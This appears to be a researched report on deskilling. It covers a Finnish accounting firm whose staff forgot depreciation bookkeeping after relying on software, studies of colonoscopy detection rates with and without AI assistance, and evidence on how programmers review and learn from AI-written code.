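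Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found the case by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 of the firm's employees about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned struggling without the program. The researchers kept returning to the firm until September 2020. They also spoke to two managers at the company that sold the program and to an official of the national association of accounting firms. In total, they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people.

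Their 2018 conference paper, based on the first 18 interviews, says the firm used the program for over a decade. The 2023 journal article says seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The later figure is probably better, because the researchers had by then questioned the team leader again about how the program was introduced.

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies, including energy producers with a lot of expensive equipment. The program followed fixed rules and did not use AI, according to Rinta-Kahila, in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

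### One machine with two values

Fixed assets are things a company buys to use for years, such as machinery and buildings. The company spreads the cost over those years, which accountants call *depreciation*. In Finland, where the 2018 paper places the firm, a company may depreciate the same machine at two rates. It follows its own plan in its books, while for tax it can normally deduct up to 25 percent of the remaining value each year, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*.

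Suppose a company buys a machine for €10,000, plans to write it off in equal amounts over ten years, and claims the full tax deduction:

| Year | Planned depreciation | Tax depreciation | Value under the plan | Value for tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | €2,500 | €9,000 | €7,500 | €1,500 |
| 2 | €1,000 | €1,875 | €8,000 | €5,625 | €2,375 |
| 3 | €1,000 | €1,406 | €7,000 | €4,219 | €2,781 |

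To claim the larger deduction, the company has to record the difference in a separate account. Its accountant adds €1,500 to that account in the first year, €875 in the second and €406 in the third. From the fifth year the tax depreciation is smaller than the planned amount, so she has to start reducing the account. If she forgets these entries, the books won't show why the two values differ.

Mistakes are hard to trace because each year's tax figure depends on the one before. If the accountant takes 25 percent of the original price in the second year, she deducts €2,500 instead of €1,875, and the tax value ends up €625 too low. Each later deduction starts from the wrong value, and the error shrinks by a quarter every year. By the end of the fifth year it is €264. Nobody entered that amount, so searching the records for it won't find the mistake. The tax rules also pool all of a company's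 machinery into one sum, so the total doesn't show which machine the mistake involves.

Real clients have many assets, and the rules change. Companies could deduct up to 50 percent for new machinery brought into use between 2020 and 2025, for example. If the books show more depreciation than the tax rules allow, the company puts the unused part "on a shelf" for later years and reports it on a separate form. The main form, *Itemization of Reserves, Revaluations, and Depreciation of Fixed Assets 2026*, has 11 lines for movable assets alone and similar lists for five other kinds of asset. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the law and official guidance give little practical help with this work, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

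### Removing the program

Before 2008 the accountants did much of this work by hand. With the program, they entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax form. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The program also supplied wording for answers to likely questions from the tax office.

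In 2015 senior managers replaced both this program and the main accounting system with a single general system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. Rinta-Kahila said in iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that managers expected fixed-asset accountants to be able to do the work themselves.

The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything the old program did. The old program also recorded the depreciation difference. According to the 2018 paper, the people planning the change took this for a "luxury feature" and left it out. Nobody made the entries by hand either. Amy, one of the accountants (all names are pseudonyms), said that she and her colleagues "kind of didn't even know" that the program made these entries or that anyone needed to.

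The published accounts differ on who discovered the mistake. In the 2018 paper, the accountants noticed that balance sheets didn't match and found two years of entries missing. In the 2023 article, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches some months after the change. In Rinta-Kahila's later summary, a client found the mistake. If outsiders did find the errors first, the firm's own checks missed them even after its accountants went back to preparing the figures themselves.

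### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback model, a diagram in which effects loop back to strengthen their causes. The model starts with a burdensome task, which people can ease slowly, by practising attentively until it becomes easy, or at once, by handing it to software. The researchers adapted the model from a pattern in management theory called "shifting the burden". In one of their examples, a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly. The coffee helps immediately, so the person puts off dealing with the lack of sleep.

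The firm's program almost never made mistakes, and the accountants became complacent. They paid less attention to how it reached its results and rarely opened the help function that explained its calculations. They also stopped keeping up with the tax rules. Amy recalled tuning out during internal training because the vendor would build any changes into the program anyway. Finally, they stopped checking the results before sending reports to the tax office. When the office asked questions, an accountant called Mary copied out the program's suggested answers without thinking much about them.

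Each of these lapses reduced the accountants' skill, which made the task harder to do by hand and made leaving it to the program seem more sensible.

Managers were part of a similar loop. The program saved time, which improved the firm's performance, so they saw little reason to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended the vendor's courses and passed the knowledge on. The courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested their knowledge. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost the program and its main source of expertise at about the same time.

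The researchers built the model from what people remembered, without equations or measurements, so it gives a plausible sequence of events but cannot show how strong each link was. They later showed a version to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it realistic. This suggests the problem is familiar in the trade, though the agreement of four people does not test the model.

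The interviews suggest that the firm more likely became complacent than knowingly let the skill decline, as the managers in Gan and Gan's model do. Carol, who ran the accounting centre and knew the task well, was surprised when an accountant could say only that certain figures came from the program's report. John, the team leader, said that "we did not recognize" the possibility of losing skills. However, the researchers' list of interview themes includes one instance of someone raising the risk without acting on it, so the firm may have had some warning.

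### Why nobody noticed

The accountants' loss of skill went unnoticed partly because their reports had improved, which made them seem more skilled. Before 2008 the reports had often contained errors and unclear items, which led to regular exchanges with the tax office. With the program those exchanges almost stopped, and internal reviews found no problems.

The accountants had no reason to doubt themselves either. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, said "there was no danger" because the program worked. The help function and the vendor's advisers may have added to this confidence, since the accountants could always get an explanation from them.

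Legal responsibility did not make the accountants more careful. According to the 2018 paper, misconduct in tax reporting can raise the company's tax bill and, in extreme cases, send the accountant to prison. But the threat of punishment has little effect on people who never see any errors. If the accountants had prepared a few clients' reports by hand while the program was still running, they could have compared their figures with the program's.

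### Relearning from old files and outside experts

The firm first had to correct its clients' accounts. It hired consultants from the program's vendor, who used a spreadsheet to trace the missing amounts and then produced correct tax reports. An accountant called Donna said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. She also recalled a client asking how it could trust the firm's figures now.

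The consultants did the same job as recalled experts, though they were not former employees and so were not strictly recalled. Like the engineers Ford hired from its suppliers, they had kept practising at another company. Neither paper mentions any attempt to bring back the key user.

The accountants then retaught themselves the task. They could still open old client records in an offline version of the program, so they compared its results with their own and worked backwards to find its method. This helped with the simpler cases. It was possible partly because the program applied fixed rules. Software that can give different answers to the same question would be much harder to learn from this way.

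They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, which became compulsory. As they learned, the accountants wrote manuals that recorded some of what the previous generation had known only from practice.

By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the program, the staff's skills were clearly improving. The researchers do not report whether they ever returned to their former level, or what the errors, consultants and training cost. One accountant who used to do mainly general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. John called the period "really excruciating".

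*AI Debris* (2026) cites the 2018 paper to argue that organisations often wrongly expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system. This firm's managers made that mistake, although the software was not AI. But one case doesn't establish how common the mistake is, and the firm's staff began to regain the skill once they had to use it.

### Forgotten or never learned

Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they may not all have lost the same thing. According to the 2018 paper, one of them, evidently Amy, had never managed fixed assets before the program arrived, in which case she never developed the skill rather than forgetting it. The 2023 article, however, describes Amy and Mary as experienced in ordinary depreciation but without Sue's deeper knowledge. The clearest evidence of forgetting therefore comes from Sue, and from John's admission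 that his team's skills "had eroded".

Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the seven years. The researchers relied on what people remembered in interviews more than a year after the change. Some of those people wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how badly they were coping. But professionals have little to gain from admitting that they forgot part of their job. The missing entries are stronger evidence than anyone's opinion of their own skill, although the researchers learned about the entries from interviews too.

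The accountants' story is plausible given research on memory. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites work in which people who had not used a skill for a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. That drop would put an average performer in roughly the bottom tenth of a freshly trained group. Mental skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones. These figures measure decline from the end of training, so someone with years of practice may forget more slowly.

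People can also struggle without a tool for reasons other than lost skill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots, six of them students, to work without them for four days. The participants underestimated how long tasks would take, put some off and accepted lower standards in others. The researchers concluded that people had organised their work around the tool, and warned against treating these difficulties as a loss of skill. Organising work around a tool could also explain the accountants' longer hours, but not why they didn't know that a required entry existed.

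Experiments on withdrawing AI have had mixed results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes experiments in which 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The review also notes that customer-support workers kept some of their productivity gains when their AI system went down. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which using AI for a task did not detectably harm people's answers when they were questioned about it without AI immediately afterwards.

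Unlike the accounting study, these experiments measured performance, but they were far too short to show the effects of seven years of reliance. Long-term evidence from workplaces is scarce. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists only a disputed study of colonoscopy, a parallel with aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

### A manager who would still automate

According to Rinta-Kahila, the firm's accounting manager still considers the program highly beneficial and thinks complacency simply caught his team off guard. The manager is apparently John, who had managed the program's introduction and so had some stake in its reputation. But he also had a business reason to value it, as he told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that managing fixed assets by hand could use up almost all of them.

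He may well be right. The program gave the firm seven years of nearly faultless reports and freed its accountants for other work. But the firm then had to pay for repairs, damaged its relationship with at least one client and took about two years to relearn the work. Nobody has published how many hours or how much money the firm saved or lost. It might have avoided most of these losses by keeping the program, or by retraining its staff before dropping it. John still saw some good in the return to manual work, because his team could now better judge whether a figure made sense.

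The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in its new system. It also changed how its teams worked. Carol wanted the accountants to solve problems among themselves and turn to the team leader only as a last resort, so that the knowledge would no longer depend on one person.

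## Polish endoscopists before and after AI assistance

In late 2021, four medical centres in Poland began using AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. Within about three months, their doctors were finding precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without AI (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The centres had records of what each doctor found before and after they began using AI, whereas the accounting firm's staff could describe what they had forgotten only from memory.

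### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall while slowly pulling the camera back. She looks for and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Her *adenoma detection rate* is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

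The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, so it depends on the patients as well as on her. It does not give the share of adenomas she finds, because nobody knows how many she missed. Suppose 40 percent of patients have an adenoma and she finds one in 71 percent of those patients. Her rate is 0.40 × 0.71, or 28.4 percent. It would fall to 22.4 percent if she became less observant and found adenomas in only 56 percent of the patients who had them, or if she stayed equally observant but only 31.5 percent of her patients had one.

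*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI system that the Polish centres used, Olympus's ENDO-AID. A neural network analyses the camera's picture and draws a green box on the doctor's screen around anything shaped or structured like a growth. The doctor decides whether the box contains something worth removing, and also has to keep looking for growths that the AI has not marked.

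### The fall in examinations without AI

The centres introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a trial called ACCEPT. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from this period, up to 9 March 2022, with examinations from 8 September 2021 until the centres introduced the AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system.

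The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations (145 of 648) afterwards. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but its size is uncertain.

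Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The odds of finding an adenoma (examinations that found one divided by those that did not) were therefore 31 percent lower after the AI arrived.

### Different patients and busier centres

The later patients included more men (45 percent, up from 38) and were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Both differences could affect the detection rate, because the doctors found adenomas more often in men than in women, and more than twice as often in patients over 60 as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men should have raised the rate. The lower age would have reduced it, but adjusting for sex and age barely changed the result.

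The adjustment could cover only what the centres had recorded, and more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. Zhou also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to unaided examinations.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which may have changed the mix of patients because the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. If those people had fewer adenomas, the adenoma detection rate should also have been low on days with AI. It was 25.3 percent on those days, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI in the autumn, although a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

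Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same figures to suggest that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and that the AI made up only part of the loss. The Polish data fit either explanation. If the doctors did get worse, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in their unaided groups had also been using it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

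The suspension also affected workload. The centres did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase could have affected the result. But these figures exclude the screening that stopped in January, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations.

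Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the endoscope, and they list this as a limitation. These data would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. Even shorter withdrawal times would not have ruled out an effect of AI, since doctors used to its help might also look less carefully when it is off.

### Few doctors and unclear secondary results

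The study had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably, but adenoma detection rates fell much more in some groups of doctors than in others. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the women. One centre's rate fell from 39.7 to about 28 percent, while another's barely changed.

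Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the largest falls may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the falls were larger at some centres than at others. It is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four, because the centres were not chosen for having good results that autumn. In comments to The Hospitalist, the researchers argued that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour.

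The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43. Chance could explain the difference, but it is a fall of about a fifth, in line with the fall in the main measure. It therefore gives little support to another objection from critics, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with other measures not clearly getting worse.

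Their point is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and carry a higher risk of cancer. The doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. These growths are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of almost half. The doctors may have missed more small growths while still noticing the conspicuous ones, or the study may have been too small to detect a decline. They found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare.

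The main measure also left out *sessile serrated lesions*, flat growths that are easy to miss and can lead to cancer. Replying to letters in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed with two critics that including these lesions might have shown a larger decline, but said this needed testing.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. That would be automation complacency persisting on days without AI, more than deskilling.

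The Polish study cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. Doctors who wait for the AI's green boxes may search less systematically, and may not immediately return to their old way of looking when the boxes disappear. But the experiment did not test whether the habit persisted after the AI was turned off.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. They suggest that if AI reliably detects growths, doctors can practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each finding. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. In the Polish centres, the detection rate on days with AI remained below the rate without AI in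 the autumn, so there is no sign that such a shift helped patients there.

### What a randomised trial would need

ACCEPT randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, but every doctor in the study used the AI. The trial could therefore test the immediate effect of AI on a patient's examination, but not how months of using it affect a doctor. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wrote the journal's commentary, wanted such studies to compare doctors' behaviour as well as their results, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

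A suitable trial would randomly assign half the doctors to use AI for several months while the other half worked without it, then swap the groups. Both groups would regularly examine randomly assigned patients without AI. Comparing those examinations over the same weeks would largely remove the effects of season, workload and screening policy. The first half of the trial would give the clearest answer, because habits formed with AI might persist after the swap.

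The trial would also have to be larger than the Polish study. By the standard formula, it would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The real number would be higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and count sessile serrated lesions.

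### Taking the AI away in Norway

Nobody appears to have run such a trial yet, but Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* by withdrawing AI from doctors who had been using it. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

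The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, estimating the size by eye. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so this measure includes some that are not adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

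Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, which counts against a lasting loss of the same size. But an odds ratio of 0.76 would still mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so a substantial loss remains possible.

The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI while they had it. Their rate was higher after its removal, but the doctors with high rates did most of the later examinations, so this does not show that the group had learned from the AI. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers found an odds ratio of 1.03. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

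Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. A decline caused by habit might fade once the AI was gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and the researchers suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they mostly ignored the tool, removing it would not reveal much about dependence.

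The Norwegian study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. What they learned from another year or two of practice could therefore have hidden any loss of skill, especially among the less experienced.

### Three years in Japan and six Polish trainees

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for longer. One Japanese centre put AI in half its examination rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers tracked results over time for two groups, 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In unaided examinations, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25 percent improved, and the others showed no significant change.

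*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, called the result reassuring but noted that developers of the AI were on the research team. As in Norway, the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some harm. The editorial also wrongly said that the Polish decline occurred mainly among less experienced doctors.

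The patient groups were also imperfectly matched. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura acknowledged that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. He thought the AI was unlikely to have missed cancers, because those found were large, and attributed the difference to patient characteristics that the study had not measured. If he was right, differences in those characteristics could also have affected the adenoma figures.

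The evidence on trainees is more favourable to AI. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of examinations, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They found sessile lesions in 12.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent.

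The researchers think that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. This is plausible because the AI only draws boxes on the screen, so the trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what is in each box, whereas a programmer can let an assistant write the whole solution. But the six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and the groups may have had different mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily reflect differences between the individual doctors.

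There is still little direct evidence that AI reduces doctors' unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that none exists for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The later colonoscopy studies make a large and permanent loss less likely but do not rule out a decline while doctors regularly use AI.

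### Same doctors, fewer findings

Such a decline would matter for audit even if it were reversible. All 19 Polish doctors were still at work and as qualified as before, yet they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided examinations. If the cause was a change in the doctors, the centres had lost audit capacity without anyone leaving. Recalling former colleagues would have added staff without correcting the habits of the doctors already there.

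The doctors may not have noticed that their detection rate had fallen. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure the doctors' confidence, but *AI as Teammate* cites research in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors while remaining just as confident. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports an American survey in which 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but a doctor can have this fear without knowing whether their own detection rate has fallen.

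Some lost skills may turn out not to matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, the technology could deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Doctors' skill at finding polyps could also stop mattering if AI missed so few that their own search added nothing. A hospital would need evidence of that before disregarding how well its doctors search.

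Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. The Polish centres could do so only because the trial switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that uses AI in every examination would have to schedule some without it.

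## Checking software and proofs written by AI

In software, and increasingly in mathematics, AI produces the work and people check it afterwards, whereas the Polish endoscopists examined every patient themselves while AI drew boxes on the screen. Mathematicians can use a program that rejects any invalid step in a proof. Programmers have nothing as strict for most code, so they rely on tests, other AI systems and colleagues who read the code when they have time.

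### Who still looks at the code

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes and reviews about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. That figure covers one team. The head of product for Claude Code told Willison, a programmer and blogger, that an internal AI agent was responsible for 65 percent of the changes in Anthropic's product engineering. At Google, AI now generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

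In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code at the time, but an engineer can steer a change without typing any of it, for example by telling an AI model to try a different fix. The figure implies that about 12 percent of changes needed no human involvement, but it does not show how carefully anyone read the rest.

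Reviewing code has become the slow part of software development. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks, and *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes the same shift at Google. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year. If its engineers had spent the same hours on review as before, they would have had a third as much time for each line.

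In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of more than 100 developers, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though the careful readers reported this less often.

In every group with up to seven years' experience, 10 to 13 percent of developers read every line, compared with at least half of those with eight years or more. Someone with eight years' experience in 2026 learned to program before AI could write much code, so the survey cannot show whether today's beginners will become careful readers in time or whether the habit comes from having written code by hand. If it comes from writing code by hand, software firms are relying on the skills of an earlier generation, as the process plants Bainbridge described in 1983 were.

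Another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), asked developers to compare their work with and without AI. With AI, they less often stepped through a program line by line to see what it did, read documentation or reviewed colleagues' changes. They more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they may still be practising debugging while doing less of the reading that helps them understand a program.

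### Anthropic's engineers on their own skills

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work done with Claude Code (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Staff used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They checked the rest, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences.

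Some feared becoming worse at checking Claude's work. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it is close to Bainbridge's argument. One engineer worried more about this problem than about losing the ability to do the work alone.

The engineers were also handing over the kind of work that teaches people to check. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55 percent of engineers. One engineer said that people who track down a difficult bug by hand learn how the system works, because they read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. They skip that reading when Claude goes straight to the problem.

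A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way". A talented junior engineer might have suggested the same thing, and it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

Other engineers were less worried. One accepted that their own skills were fading but said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". The accounting firm's staff did begin to recover theirs, though it took about two years and outside help. Several engineers compared AI to earlier programming languages that took over low-level chores such as managing a computer's memory. One noted that most programmers lost a deep understanding of memory, but software development carried on. The comparison is limited because those languages follow fixed rules and programmers seldom need to inspect the result, whereas an AI model can misinterpret a request.

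Some engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice, much as Bainbridge recommended short periods of manual control. Nobody tested whether this works, or whether anyone's skills had declined. The respondents were volunteers, their answers were not anonymous, and their employer sells Claude. They were using models that Anthropic has since replaced.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew more about the subject of a task succeeded more often. But on coding tasks, people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers, so knowing what a program is for may matter more than knowing how to write one. The analysis counted passing tests as evidence of success, so it could miss faults that the tests didn't cover.

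### Learning with an assistant

In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who had used an AI assistant scored 17 points lower on a quiz about an unfamiliar library than those who had not. The library, Trio, runs several operations at once in the programming language Python, which all the participants used at least weekly. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The quiz had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

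The 26 people who had the assistant, which was based on GPT-4o, were not significantly faster on average than the 26 without AI, even though it could have done all the writing. This was partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Everyone with the assistant finished, while four people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest on debugging because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. It was smallest on code reading, perhaps because both groups read a similar amount of code. They had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

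They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the assisted participants by how they had used the AI:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
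| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Participants who handed everything over to the AI finished only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked it about concepts. Those who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The trial found no slowdown, and its quiz covered only one library.

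Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the unaided group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and relied on screen recordings. An employer who wants to know what its programmers can do without AI would probably have to supervise the test too.

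Programmers now often use agents, which edit code directly instead of answering questions about it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

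The students with the agent produced better games in less time, but their understanding of their code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand least. When everyone had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better because they started with more complete games. Once the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent group did worse.

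Among students who had the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which students could check them. The accounting firm had the same problem when its program's excellent reports made its staff look more skilled. The experiment was short, though, and its students did not know anyone would ask how their code worked. Professionals responsible for a program for years have more reason to learn how it works.

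*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for signs in their records that AI was doing the practice for them. Users with stronger signs tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The study suggests that these contests select for people who use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. It is observational, so people who were losing interest may have both improved less and relied more on AI.

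### Amazon adds review after failures

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe failures in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such rule.

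The evidence that Amazon slowed down some changes is better. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that the measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems. An early version of an internal document also named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for.

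Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer looking for programming mistakes might well have approved the change, because catching the problem would have required someone who knew the wiki was out of date.

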